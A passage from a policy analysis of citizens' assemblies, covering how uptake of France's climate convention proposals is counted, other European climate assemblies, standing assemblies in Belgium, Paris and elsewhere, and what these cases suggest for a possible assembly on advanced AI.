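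People can present the convention as a success or a failure by choosing how to count the partly adopted proposals. The adoption rate exceeds 60% only if these are added to the fully adopted ones, which gives 71% in the 2025 study and 83% in Bourdeaud and Ollivier's count. Yet Bourdeaud and Ollivier summarize the implementation as around 10% to 20%. They also say that the law put only 15 proposals into effect, "less than 10%", though 15 out of 149 is slightly more than 10%.

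The number of proposals counted as partially adopted also depends on whether an announcement is enough. The convention's members wanted the tax allowance for driving to work to depend on a car's emissions. The government announced only a special rate for electric cars and, according to Réseau Action Climat's comments on the budget, hadn't yet introduced it.

The proposal on advertising shows how one measure can fall into several categories. The members wanted to ban advertisements in all media for the products and services with the highest emissions, using a carbon score to identify them. *Écart entre les mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (February 2021) compares this with the government's bill, which banned advertisements only for fossil fuels and relied on voluntary codes for everything else. The parliamentary majority rejected amendments to extend the ban to SUVs, other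 high-emission cars and flights for short stays. According to Réseau Action Climat (2021), the majority's reasons included freedom of expression, freedom of enterprise and a preference for informing consumers over prohibition.

So a company could no longer advertise petrol but could still advertise the SUV that burns it. There are at least four defensible ways to code this:

- Rejected, because the central idea, a ban based on a product's emissions, is missing. Courant lists the proposal among those the bill excluded.
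- Modified, because the law does ban some of the advertisements that the members wanted to ban.
- Not yet implemented, if the coder asks what is in force and the ban still lacks a decree. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale nearly six months after the law passed, the government's own schedule suggested that it had issued only about 10% of the implementing texts.
- No effect, if the government would have banned fossil fuel advertisements without the convention.

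The last possibility is the hardest to test. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* points out, in discussing assemblies in Gdansk, Poland, that a match between a recommendation and a later policy doesn't show that one caused the other. Averchenkova and colleagues offer some evidence of influence. Several of the convention's recommendations were not part of the established political debate before it met, so it's hard to dismiss the adoption of one of those as a coincidence.

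All these counts also give a minor measure the same weight as a major one. Compulsory renovation of buildings counts as one proposal, and so does a requirement for company travel plans. The government's impact study instead estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target. The High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, thought the figure was lower. Nobody had worked out whether the members' full package would have reached the target.

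On balance, 20% is the most credible figure for full implementation, because it comes from the latest count and from researchers who set out to trace each recommendation. The 51% counted as "modified" is much less informative, because the term can cover anything from a later start date to the loss of a proposal's main purpose. A convenor could make the next count more useful by dividing each proposal into parts before responding. For the advertising ban, these would be the products, media, start date and penalties. Readers could then see that the government accepted one category of product and refused the rest.

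### Which proposals did better

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. Its treatment of the ban on new airports, compared with its treatment of help for people buying electric cars, fits the preference for incentives. Incentives cost public money but create few organised opponents, while a ban gives the affected industry a reason to fight it.

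The second pattern supports giving members legal and technical help. The detail may not be what persuaded ministers, though, because advisers probably found it easiest to add detail to ideas that officials already considered workable. Legal drafting didn't protect the members' proposal to make ecocide a crime, which the government disliked and reduced to a lesser offence.

The first pattern is discouraging for an assembly on advanced AI. A recommendation to delay a model's release or withdraw access to it calls for regulation that would directly hurt a few powerful companies. A government that treated this recommendation as France treated the convention's proposals would be more likely to fund safety research or ask developers for voluntary commitments than to adopt it.

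### What the broken promise did to trust

The convention met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response. Members gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 for the follow-up to their proposals, and 2.5 for how far it would help to reach the emissions target fairly. About 20 of the 96 members who cast valid votes on the follow-up gave it zero, apparently as a protest. Without them the average would have been only about 4.2. Members gave the new offence of ecocide 2.7, according to Natura Sciences. A source at the environment ministry said the low grades were no surprise.

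The same members gave 7.6 out of 10 when asked how far citizens' assemblies could improve democratic life. They blamed the government more than the method. Some of their anger also faded. Grist quotes two members who felt proud or lucky to have taken part once the bill was going through Parliament, although both said it differed from what they had proposed. Both were willing to speak to a journalist, so they may not be typical. Courant reports that others regretted trusting the government and voting against referendums.

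The public was sceptical from early on. In surveys by Giraudet and colleagues, many respondents thought the convention was useless because the government would adopt only the measures it liked. Between spring and autumn 2020, confidence that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues fell from 32% to 28%, and support for a permanent assembly of 150 citizens with a veto over laws fell from 68% to 63%. With about 1,000 people in each survey, these drops are close to what chance alone could produce. Both surveys came before the government published its bill, so they don't measure how most of the weakening of the proposals affected trust. Landemore and her co-author cite a poll from February 2021, the month the bill was published, in which 55% thought governments should automatically carry out an assembly's recommendations.

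The government did not have to answer formally for the promise. In May 2021 the deputy Paula Forteza, on behalf of a member of the public, put a written question to the environment minister about the "without filter" commitment. The parliamentary record, Forteza (2021), *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, shows that she renewed the question in January 2022 and that it lapsed in June, when her term ended.

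Thierry Pech, who co-chaired the governance committee, wants the law to set out a convenor's commitments so that members can enforce them. He makes this case in *Citizen's Climate Convention*, published by the French think tank Terra Nova. Courant would prefer a commitment from the start to a referendum on the whole report. Either would have helped, but a convenor could also begin with a narrower promise that it has the power to keep, such as presenting the members' text to Parliament alongside its own version and explaining each difference. France instead lowered expectations. In 2025 the head of the governance committee told members of the country's third convention that they would not be writing the law.

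## The record of the other national climate assemblies

France's difficulties were fairly typical. European governments, parliaments and campaigners have convened at least ten other national climate assemblies. CAST, a British research centre, reviewed 25 academic publications for its briefing *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) and concluded that few of these assemblies have had a clear effect on policy, but that effects can take longer to appear than people expect.

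In the table, "no sound count" means there is no published, recommendation-by-recommendation record that outsiders can check. A dash means there is no reliable total.

| Country and year | Convenor | Members | Recommendations | Duty to respond | Best evidence on uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2017 | Parliament | 99 | 13 | Yes, by parliamentary resolution | Parliamentary committee took up most of them; no sound count of what became law |
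| United Kingdom, 2020 | Six House of Commons committees | 108 | More than 50 | No | No sound count |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Scottish Government, at parliament's insistence | 106 | 81 | Yes, in law | None shown to have changed policy; 19 uncertain |
| Denmark, 2020–22 | Climate ministry | 99 | More than 100 | None in law | No sound count |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society groups | 160 | 84 | No | No sound count |
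| Spain, 2021–22 | Government | 100 | 172 | Prime minister's promise | No sound count; government claims about a third |
| Austria, 2022 | Climate ministry | 84 at the end | 93 | None in law | No sound count |
| Luxembourg, 2022 | Government | 100 | 56 | None in law | No sound count |
| Sweden, 2024 | Researchers | 60 | – | No | No sound count |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Government | 175 | 13 adopted, in 82 parts | Yes, by prior commitment | Cabinet accepted 41 parts; too early to count what it has carried out |

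Eight of the ten assemblies have no reliable count, so nobody can calculate an average to compare with the French estimates of 10% to 20%. The recommendations also differ too much in scope for an average to be useful. Ireland's 13 were mostly broad statements of policy, while Spain's 172 included many small measures.

In *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy minipublics. They found gaps in the research, including on how minipublics affect accountability and justice.

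### Ireland's parliamentary committee

The Irish assembly that sat from 2016 to 2018 is best known for its work on abortion, but its members also spent two weekends in autumn 2017 on climate change. They approved 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. These included higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, a tax on farm emissions, and an independent body with the power to hold the state to account.

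In July 2018 parliament set up an all-party committee to consider the assembly's report. In March 2019, after several months of hearings, the committee published its own proposals, which were more detailed than the assembly could have produced in two weekends. For example, the assembly's members had supported higher carbon taxes in principle, and the committee proposed a rate of €80 a tonne by 2030. It didn't endorse the tax on emissions from farming, which was the country's largest source of greenhouse gases and had one of its strongest lobbies.

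The government drew on the committee's work for its climate plan of June 2019. The climate law that followed in July 2021 committed the state to climate neutrality by 2050, introduced five-year carbon budgets and strengthened the council that advises on them.

Ireland is the best example of an assembly's recommendations contributing to a law. The committee turned them into proposals that politicians from several parties had already debated and could defend as their own. But the assembly was one of several influences on the law. Irish pupils joined the school climate strikes, the Green Party did well in the 2019 local and European elections and entered government in 2020, and the state faced penalties for missing EU targets. Ireland might well have passed a stronger law without the assembly, though perhaps later or with less agreement between parties.

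### Britain and Scotland

The British assembly of 2020 had no comparable route into law. Its members considered how the country could reach net zero emissions by 2050 and reported to the House of Commons committees that had convened them. Those committees can hold inquiries and question ministers but can't make policy. The ministers who would have had to carry out the recommendations hadn't asked for them and had no duty to respond to them.

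Scotland's assembly, which began later that year, had a legal right to a government response. Einhauser (2025) traced all 81 of its recommendations in her master's thesis, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?* For each one, she compared government policy before and after the assembly, then asked whether the government would have made the same decision, at the same time and in the same form, without the assembly. She assumed no effect unless there was fairly strong evidence of one.

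She rated 64 of the recommendations as more ambitious than existing policy, although a single additional element was enough for that rating. She couldn't show that any of the 81 had changed policy. For 62 she was fairly confident that there had been no effect, and for the other 19 the evidence didn't settle the matter. The 62 divide as follows:

- The government did not take up 30.
- It already had or planned the policy in 10.
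- In 22, it already planned one part and did not take up another.

The thesis has obvious limits. Einhauser got six interviews from 53 requests and did the coding alone. She writes in her summary that the recommendations "had no impact", which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports, since she could not rule out an effect for 19 of them. But most of her interviewees had some reason to exaggerate the assembly's success, because they had helped to run or support it. One of them, a Scottish Green Party representative, couldn't think of any recommendation that had become policy or law and wasn't already in preparation.

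This result is surprising because the organisers did much of what experts recommend. The government published a 162-page response, and the members met for an extra weekend to discuss it with two ministers. The assembly's secretariat stayed on for a year to promote the recommendations, and members met ministers from across the government. Evidently, a government with a duty to respond may still change nothing, because it can meet that duty by describing what it is already doing.

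### The Dutch assembly and the cabinet's answer

The Dutch government sent 70,000 invitations to its climate assembly in November 2024, and more than 4,000 people applied, according to Omroep Brabant's *Francis (52) adviseert de Tweede Kamer*, an interview with one of the members. The response rate of about 6% was slightly above what is typical. The 175 people selected were asked how the country could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate.

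IO+'s *Citizens' Climate Assembly* (2025) reports that the assembly's members met for seven weekends and made 23 proposals. Thirteen received more than 75% support, and the other ten, with between 56% and 74%, fell short of the assembly's threshold. The members presented their advice on 1 December 2025.

The Dutch government had promised at the start to give a reasoned answer to every recommendation, and the House of Representatives had agreed to debate the result. The cabinet published its reply, *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat Reactie van het kabinet op het advies* (2026), on 29 May. It divides the 13 adopted recommendations into 82 parts and gives a decision on each.

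| Subject | Accepted | To decide later | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Goods | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| General | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 18 | 23 |

The government's press release *Kabinet neemt helft van het Nationale Burgerberaad Klimaat meteen over* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) announces that the cabinet is adopting half the proposals at once. The count is accurate, but it includes the seven parts under "general", all of which the cabinet accepted. These cover matters such as a register of lobbyists and a bigger say for young people. Without them, the share falls to 45%.

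The cabinet can also count a proposal as accepted when it has only agreed to look into it. For example, the members wanted to change the rules on storing food, and the cabinet will explore how European rules could change. The parts it refused include emissions trading for farming, a longer guarantee period for products, and a target of 25% organic farmland by 2030.

Omroep Brabant interviewed a member of the assembly, a warehouse worker who had worked on the recommendation about commuting, which included doubling the tax-free allowance for cycling to work to 50 cents a kilometre. The cabinet rejected the increase, accepted clear agreements on working from home, and postponed its decision on other measures to encourage cycling. According to an estimate the assembly commissioned, its whole package would cut annual Dutch CO2 emissions by 4% to 12%. Adopting only some of the measures would not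 necessarily achieve a proportional share of that cut.

Still, the format of the reply is clearly better than that of the French and Spanish responses. A reader can look up each part of the advice and see whether the cabinet accepted it and, if not, why. For instance, the cabinet refused a levy on recycled material from outside Europe because it would break World Trade Organization rules. The cabinet also promised to report on progress every September for two years and to meet the members again a year after they delivered their advice.

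The House debated the advice in November 2026. Van Oosterhout (2026), in *Motie van het lid Van Oosterhout over bij de voorjaarsbesluitvorming de deelaanbevelingen*, proposed that the cabinet consider the postponed parts in its spring budget decisions. A motion by Alexander Kops of the PVV, a radical-right party, would have discarded the advice and ruled out any future climate assembly. Joop's *Ultrarechtse partijen halen neus op voor bezorgde burgers*, a hostile article on a Dutch opinion site, lists six other parties, groups and individual members who backed Kops's motion.

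### Adopting what was already planned

Authorities often adopt the recommendations that suit their existing plans and leave the rest, which researchers call cherry-picking. They can also present policies they already had as a response to the assembly. Both practices raise the apparent rate of uptake, even if the assembly has changed nothing.

Spain's response to its climate assembly is hard to check. In July 2023, eleven days before a general election, the prime minister's office emailed the members a report on the status of their 172 recommendations. According to the report, institutions had implemented about a third, and some of these were already in effect. The email was confidential, so *Impact Evaluation of the Spanish Citizens’ Climate Assembly* (Fernández-Martínez and Bates, 2023) describes it using notes from an interview with a member.

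The measures in the email included low-emission zones under a climate law that parliament had passed before the assembly met. Other measures had begun later, but there was no evidence that the recommendations had prompted them. Fernández-Martínez and Bates see signs of cherry-picking and conclude that nobody can verify how many of the measures resulted from the assembly.

The Dutch cabinet's reply is public, but as with the French proposals, a match between the assembly's recommendations and government measures doesn't alone show whether the assembly influenced those measures. One of the cabinet's main examples is a scheme for trading in an old petrol or diesel car for a used electric one, which it had already announced on 20 April. Another is support for repairs under an EU directive that the Netherlands had to implement anyway.

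The Scottish figures give some idea of how large the error could be. At least 32 of the 81 recommendations overlapped with existing policy or plans (10 that the government already had or planned, and 22 that it partly planned). A government that counted every overlap as a success could therefore have claimed an uptake rate of about 40% without changing any decision. The Spanish claim of a third and the Dutch claim of half are consistent with the assemblies having had a large effect or no effect.

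Counting matches can also miss real effects. A minister who already favours a measure may use an assembly's support to win an argument with colleagues, or to introduce the measure a year earlier. *Impact of Citizen Engagement* (Rosa, 2026), a report from the European Commission's research centre, describes indirect routes like these and suggests that people may underestimate the effect on policy. But much of its evidence comes from public administrations that ran such exercises, and they have an interest in reporting that the effort was worthwhile.

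A convenor could make the question much easier to answer by publishing a list of its existing and planned measures before the first session. Each entry should include a budget and a stage, because a government could otherwise protect itself by filling the list with vague intentions. Anyone could then compare the list with the later response. The list would also help the members; interviewees in Scotland thought that some recommendations duplicated existing policy because members hadn't heard enough about it.

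### Why some recommendations get further

Researchers offer several explanations for uptake, but ten assemblies are too few to separate them. Ireland, for example, had only a few recommendations, good timing and a committee to take them forward, so its experience can't show which of these mattered most.

An assembly's convenor needs some power over the policy. The German and Swedish assemblies lacked the formal authority a government could have given them, and the British one answered to committees without executive power. But a government can convene an assembly without really wanting it. The Scottish parliament required one after an amendment by the Greens, so climate officials had to deal with an assembly they hadn't chosen. Several of their colleagues in other departments were unprepared when the recommendations arrived.

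A government can act on advice most easily while it is preparing a law or a budget. The political scientist Graham Smith, who chairs a European network on climate assemblies, reports in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* that several took place just after an authority had agreed a new policy. Spain's assembly met after parliament had passed the climate law. In the Netherlands, the new cabinet took office shortly before the spring 2026 budget decisions, so the next chances to fund a recommendation were in September 2026 and spring 2027. Organisers can avoid some of this delay by checking the budget calendar first.

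A broad remit tends to produce a long list of recommendations. Scotland's assembly considered how the whole country should change to tackle the climate emergency fairly, and made 81 recommendations. Spain's considered both cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and made 172. A government that receives so many can easily find some it likes and say little about the others. One Scottish interviewee thought members should have been encouraged more to prioritise. A broad remit also brings in matters the convenor doesn't control. Of the Scottish recommendations, 36 fell wholly or partly outside the Scottish Government's powers, though two interviewees thought the government could still have done more.

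Someone also has to take responsibility for the recommendations once the assembly ends. Spain's climate office set up no structure for this in advance and later admitted it should have planned better. Scotland's secretariat worked hard but couldn't instruct a minister, and nobody replaced it when it closed. Ireland's committee was in a much stronger position because its members sat in parliament and could write their own proposals. A follow-up body therefore seems to need political authority as well as time and staff.

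A change of government can leave an assembly without a sponsor. In some Spanish regions, new governments postponed climate assemblies that their predecessors had planned. The Dutch case is more encouraging. A new cabinet inherited the duty to respond to the assembly and did so within six months. The duty did not require the cabinet to agree with the members, but it kept the process from ending when the ministers changed.

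The content of a recommendation may matter as much as any of this. Einhauser cites a large study of local participation in Spain, in which authorities were less likely to take up proposals that cost more or challenged existing policy. The Dutch reply broadly fits this pattern, since the cabinet readily accepted proposals for labels, information and agreements but refused several for new obligations and tax breaks. So better organisation may help much more with recommendations that ministers haven't thought about than with ones they oppose.

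Machani and colleagues also recommend strong political commitment, effective communication and a clear purpose. These are sensible but difficult to test independently. If researchers judge a government's commitment by whether it adopted the assembly's recommendations, commitment can't explain the adoption.

### Effects on members, parties and the public

The assemblies' effects on their members are better established than their effects on policy. A year after the Spanish assembly, members said they had learned new things and felt more able to influence politics. Some had formed an association to promote the recommendations. Members remained very satisfied with the assembly even though they thought it had achieved little.

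The evidence on whether members change their behaviour is mixed. According to CAST, many people who take part in climate assemblies go on to live more sustainably, but Fernández-Martínez and Bates found no relevant change in Spain. They suggest that many of the Spanish members were environmentally conscious before they joined. That would leave less room for change, and would also mean that the assembly attracted people interested in the subject.

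In a survey of 2,050 Spanish adults, only 12% knew about the country's climate assembly, 17% found it vaguely familiar and 71% had not heard of it. Respondents still supported most of the assembly's objectives when shown them without being told their source. The members' conclusions were therefore not far from public opinion, but few voters could have punished the government for ignoring them. Scotland's assembly also received little public attention, which one interviewee blamed partly on its being entirely online.

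Assemblies can help a political party that already agrees with them. Einhauser's Green interviewee said the Scottish assembly strengthened the party's position in negotiating a governing agreement with the Scottish National Party in 2021, and doubted that the parties would have reached one without the assembly. This is one person's judgement, and Einhauser treats the effect as moderately uncertain, but if real, it is a larger effect than most individual recommendations could have had.

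The 175 members of the Dutch assembly held a wide range of views on climate, and deliberation brought them closer together. It did not do the same for the parties that received their advice, which voted along familiar lines on the Kops motion. The assembly may have had the opposite effect on its critics.

Public bodies may also learn how to run further assemblies. Spanish regions and cities have held at least four of their own, and Scottish civil servants set up a working group on using deliberation more widely. Kangro's *The Impact of Deliberative Participation in Central and Eastern Europe* finds the same pattern in Estonia and Poland, where such processes changed people's thinking and skills more than they changed policy. Local processes had closer links to the authorities that could act on them, but those authorities had less power over the causes of climate change.

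### How AI differs from climate change

Climate policy and advanced AI both involve technical evidence, uncertain future harm and burdens that fall unevenly. But they differ in ways that affect whether an assembly's advice would be useful and whether a government could act on it.

**Speed.** The Dutch process took two years, from the invitations in November 2024 to the parliamentary debate in November 2026. Ireland took three years and eight months from the assembly's last climate vote to the new law. The advice was still relevant because cars, farms and boilers change slowly, but developers can replace an AI model several times in that period. An assembly could recommend a rule for any model that reaches a given capability, but the government would still need a response deadline much shorter than six months and would have to put the rule into effect before a model reached that capability.

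**Agreement among experts.** Broad agreement on the causes of warming lets analysts estimate how much a package of measures would reduce emissions. Even so, the top of the Dutch estimate's range was three times the bottom, and economists and campaigners disagree over carbon taxes. Since AI specialists disagree about the danger itself, an AI assembly couldn't expect a comparable estimate of its recommendations' effects, and ministers could use the disagreement to dismiss recommendations they disliked.

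Most climate assemblies advised on how to meet a target that their government had already accepted. Members could concentrate on the means, and if the government preferred a different measure, anyone could ask whether it would cut emissions by as much. AI has no equivalent target. A government could ask one assembly to recommend a limit on acceptable risk and another to work out how to stay within it, but setting a target doesn't guarantee that a government will keep to it. Scotland withdrew its main emissions target in 2024, after its advisers repeatedly warned that it was no longer on course to meet it.

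Governments control building standards, fuel taxes and much of public transport, but 44% of the recommendations from Scotland's climate assembly were at least partly beyond its government's powers. A country with no leading AI developer would have even less control over advanced AI. It could regulate how a model is used within its borders, but not how it is trained abroad. A government with jurisdiction over the main developers might meet less public resistance than it does on climate, because it would need to regulate a handful of companies instead of changing how millions of people heat their homes and travel. But those companies could organise against regulation more easily than millions of households could.

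Governments publish national emissions every year, so outsiders can see whether emissions are falling under a policy, even if they disagree about the cause. AI developers hold much of the comparable evidence on AI, including test results and records of misuse. A minister might accept a recommendation for stronger safeguards and have no independent way to tell whether a company had complied. An AI assembly should ask for access to this evidence, and its publication, in the same recommendation as the safeguard, so that the government can't accept one without the other.

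Cherry-picking would be at least as easy with AI as with climate. Developers already have long safety frameworks, in which they could find something to match almost any general recommendation. Before an assembly meets, its convenor should save a dated copy of the developer's current framework and have the developer list the changes it already plans. If the developer later announces a 60-day testing period, the assembly can reasonably claim some of the credit only if the period wasn't on that list.

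## How long citizens' assemblies last as institutions

The national climate assemblies disbanded after reporting, as their convenors had planned, which is normal for citizens' assemblies. MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *From Projects to Permanence*, put the number of citizens' assemblies worldwide at over 1,000, of which only around 25 are institutionalised, typically through a law or regulation that keeps them going. The paper comes from DemocracyNext, whose staff helped design several of the 25, so it may apply the term "institutionalised" too generously. Fiket, Allegretti and Pudar Drasko (2026), in *Towards an Innovative Democracy*, agree that institutionalised assemblies seem to be very rare, but warn that the research behind this finding relies mainly on academic articles, not on a full list of institutions.

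A citizens' assembly can be stable in three senses. It can continue to exist, it can keep its powers and budget, and its recommendations can outlast the government that received them. It may achieve one without the others. In February 2024, an assembly on food gave nine recommendations to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. A committee finished discussing them in January 2025, but an early election the next month ended the parliamentary term before anyone had decided whether to adopt them.

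If an assembly writes a rule for advanced AI models that don't exist yet, the government that has to apply it may not be the one that asked for it, and somebody will have to revise the rule as the technology changes.

### Eight models compared

A standing assembly continues as an institution while its members change. The research unit of Luxembourg's parliament studied eight European models to see whether the country could have one of its own. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes some arrangements that are hardly permanent. The "mixed committees" in the table are made up of citizens and members of parliament who deliberate together.

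| Model | Legal basis | Who can start an assembly | What the authorities must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Belgium | Decree of 2019 | Citizens' council or parliament | Answer each recommendation with reasons and review progress within a year |
| Brussels mixed committees | Parliamentary rules of 2019 | Parliament, also at the suggestion of 1,000 residents | Report back to members after six to nine months |
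| Walloon mixed committees | Parliamentary rules of 2020 | Parliament, also at the suggestion of 2,000 residents | Publish a follow-up report |
| Brussels climate assembly | Ordinance of 2024 | Regional government | Reply within three months and again within twelve |
| Vorarlberg, Austria | Regional constitution and a 2013 directive | Government, parliament or 1,000 voters | Reply in public with reasons |
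| French national conventions | Organic law of 2021 | Government, parliament or the advisory chamber that hosts them | Depends on what the government promises |
| German Bundestag | A new resolution each time | Bundestag | Reply with reasons |
| EU citizens' panels | None | European Commission | Nothing by law |

All eight are consultative in practice. El Herfi and colleagues consider East Belgium's the most firmly established and the EU's panels the least. The legal texts differ most in whether they oblige anyone to act. East Belgium's parliament must hold assemblies, while the Brussels parliament "may, when it deems it useful," set up a committee.

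Costs also vary greatly. A council in Vorarlberg meets for a day and a half and costs between €10,000 and €30,000. France's convention on the end of life, which followed the one on climate, had a budget of €4.2 million. Vorarlberg has held thirteen of its regional councils since 2011, a number that a small administration can sustain.

### East Belgium

East Belgium has fewer than 100,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which created a permanent citizens' dialogue in February 2019. Organisers choose the members of each assembly by lot from residents aged 16 and over. A separate citizens' council of 24 former members chooses the topics, convenes the assemblies and monitors what politicians do with the results. Under the original decree, council members served for 18 months, and a third of them left every six months.

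On the day of the vote, Schmitz (2019) reported in *Wenn ostbelgische Bürger Politik machen* that politicians would have to justify each rejected recommendation separately. Members present their recommendations at a public meeting, hear the reply at a second, and discuss the government's actions at a third.

The Parliament of the German-speaking Community's own record, *Ausschuss III*, shows that the sixth assembly filed its recommendations on emotional skills in schools in November 2024. The full parliament adopted the final report just over 16 months later, in March 2026. That pace is reasonable for school policy but slow for AI.

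El Herfi and colleagues estimate the fixed cost at €90,000 a year, plus €50,000 to €150,000 depending on how many assemblies meet. The total of €140,000 to €240,000 is modest for a regional parliament, but it would not pay for a national assembly with travel, interpreters and technical witnesses.

The parliament revised the decree in 2024, and the citizens' council gained some powers and lost others:

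- Previously, a topic suggested by the public needed 100 signatures. Few suggestions reached that number, so parliament removed the requirement.
- At least one topic in each parliamentary term must now come from the parliament's bureau, where all the party groups are represented. Pesch, a journalist at the local broadcaster, reported that the council can choose from three proposals.
- The original plan was for one to three assemblies a year. The decree now provides for five in each five-year term, because staff and council members could not keep up with the recommendations of several assemblies at once.

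In practice, the council has gained influence beyond what the decree gives it. Originally it only had a right to written information about the follow-up. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the council now regularly arranges meetings with ministers and that its representatives sit in on parliamentary committees. Velghe and colleagues have followed the project since its conception, and at least one of them helped design it, but they also warn that parliament could come to control too much of the agenda.

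*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German site that promotes citizens' assemblies, reports that 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies were put into effect or reflected in parliament's decisions, in whole or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had some effect. These figures have the same weakness as the French counts of modified proposals. Velghe and colleagues report that, in the early years, many recommendations were too vague to become law or resembled existing policy.

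One proposal has clearly outlasted a change of government. Carnegie UK, a foundation that works on wellbeing and democracy, reports that an assembly in East Belgium proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022 and that a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. By then a new coalition was in office. But many other European governments were restricting phones in schools at the time, so East Belgium might have done the same without an assembly.

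The change of government after the June 2024 election was a mild test for the dialogue. The leading party stayed in power, and the Christian Democrats replaced the Socialists as one of its two partners. Every party had voted for the original decree and its revision. The sixth and seventh assemblies reported under the new coalition, and in March 2026 parliamentary committees answered the seventh, on how to make old age in the region attractive and fulfilling. The Socialists, now in opposition, also have a reason to protect the dialogue. According to the local broadcaster BRF, one of their deputies took part in it before she entered parliament.

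### Brussels and Wallonia

The same election had very different effects elsewhere in Belgium. The Brussels regional parliament and the city's separate French-speaking parliament had introduced mixed committees in December 2019. In the regional parliament's version, 45 residents chosen by lot sit with 15 deputies. Including deputies was meant to help the recommendations, because the same deputies sit on the standing committee that deals with the subject afterwards. In *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium*, Reuchamps, a political scientist who helped design several of the Belgian models, lists six of these committees between 2021 and 2023, on subjects including 5G, homelessness and urban noise.

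Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking region of southern Belgium, copied the idea in 2020 but held only one committee, from October 2023 to February 2024. The committee considered how to involve citizens permanently and recommended a council of 30 residents and 10 deputies with the power to start further assemblies.

Jonathan Moskovic, a former adviser to the French-speaking Brussels parliament, said in *A strong signal to the citizens*, a September 2024 interview about the Belgian models, that a new majority might find it difficult to dismantle the committees but could decide not to convene any. Swissinfo's *Are citizens' assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026) reports that neither region has started a new committee since 2024, although the rules that allow them are still in force.

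Ecolo, the French-speaking Green party, had been the committees' main sponsor, and it lost heavily in 2024. Julien Vrydagh, a Belgian researcher interviewed by Swissinfo, says that right-wing parties are now the largest force in both regions and find the committees too expensive. Official costs for Brussels are not public. The press reported €150,000 per committee, but that figure came from opposition parties, which had an interest in a high number.

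The Brussels climate assembly also began as an Ecolo project, under the region's climate minister, but it is still meeting. An ordinance gave it a legal basis in March 2024, three months before the election. The ordinance creates the assembly directly and makes Brussels Environment, the regional environment agency, its secretariat. Ministers must reply to each cycle's recommendations within three months and again within a year, and ten members chosen by lot monitor what the ministers do in the meantime.

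The third cycle took place in 2025, and the fourth, on digital policy, is due in autumn 2026. The third was a weak test of whether the assembly can outlast its sponsor, because the agency had set aside the money before the election and the parties took more than a year to agree on a new regional government. The fourth is better evidence that it can.

However, organisers cut the assembly from 100 members to 70 after the first cycle and spent the savings on recruiting a more diverse group. The fourth cycle has about 65 members, although the ordinance specifies 100. The assembly's influence on policy was limited even before the election. El Herfi and colleagues found that the government had responded publicly to the early recommendations but had carried out few concrete measures.

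### Paris, Aachen and Copenhagen

Paris's assembly has more formal powers than any of the Belgian bodies. The city council created it in October 2021 with 100 members chosen by lot. They can put questions to the council, submit formal proposals and draft a municipal resolution, which a member of the city executive can introduce. Councillors still vote on the resolution, so the assembly remains consultative.

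The city has revised the rules with each new group. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* describes the main changes:

- The first group served for 16 months, until March 2023. Later groups have served for about a year.
- Members of the first group came from the electoral roll, which left out residents from outside the EU and anyone under 18. Since 2023, 15 seats have gone to non-EU residents and five to people aged 16 or 17.
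- Members now work with city officials to turn their recommendations into legal text, and the whole assembly approves the wording before it goes to the council.

The second group used the last procedure to draft a resolution on help for homeless people. The third drafted 20 measures to give Parisians more say in decisions, which the council adopted in 2025. One of them allows the city's districts to set up their own standing assemblies, so the group helped to extend the system it belonged to. This account of the successes relies heavily on the city's own statements, and councillors can more easily adopt a text that their officials have helped to write.

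The Paris assembly gained powers under a supportive left-wing majority, which ran the city during all three of these cycles, so none of them shows what a hostile council would do. The council sets the assembly's rules, and the council elected in March 2026 can change them with another vote.

Aachen's citizens' assembly, which dates from 2023, gives residents unusual control over its agenda. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, the administration publishes a list of possible topics, and all residents can vote online to choose which one the assembly takes up. However, online votes tend to attract people who already follow city politics. A local campaign group, the city administration and others designed the model together, which may give it more defenders than an assembly designed by one minister.

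Copenhagen's assembly began in 2024 and completed its third cycle in 2026. Three cycles are enough for organisers to learn from their mistakes, but too few to show whether the city will keep the assembly when money is short or another party wants something different. The same is true of Aachen's assembly.

### Closures and cancellations

The canton of Geneva planned to hold a citizens' assembly in March 2026, where residents chosen by lot would discuss how to improve the canton's democracy. Researchers and officials had prepared for years, and a thousand people had registered to take part. At the end of February, the canton cancelled the assembly for at least that year, after a centre-right majority in the cantonal parliament passed a resolution against it. The majority objected that the project had no specific mandate, occupied a "vague institutional space" and had unclear funding.

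Those objections were partly fair. A question as broad as how to improve democracy invites general answers that governments can easily ignore. But the deputies could have asked for a narrower question or for published accounts, and either would have solved the problem without a cancellation. The organisers' more serious mistake was recruiting the public before securing parliament's support.

Swissinfo reports that Germany's new federal government abolished the "citizen participation unit" in 2025. But the unit that had coordinated the food assembly belonged to the Bundestag's administration, which answers to the Bundestag's president, not the government, so parliament's new leadership more likely made the decision. Party support was probably a factor, since the Social Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats and Left proposed the motion that created the food assembly, but the Christian Democrats,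 who won the 2025 election, did not.

Without the unit, the Bundestag can still pass a resolution to hold another assembly, but someone would first have to rebuild the staff and expertise. Assemblies have continued elsewhere in Germany despite the closure. Mehr Demokratie told Swissinfo that about 50 local processes take place each year and that activity in the federal states is at a record high.

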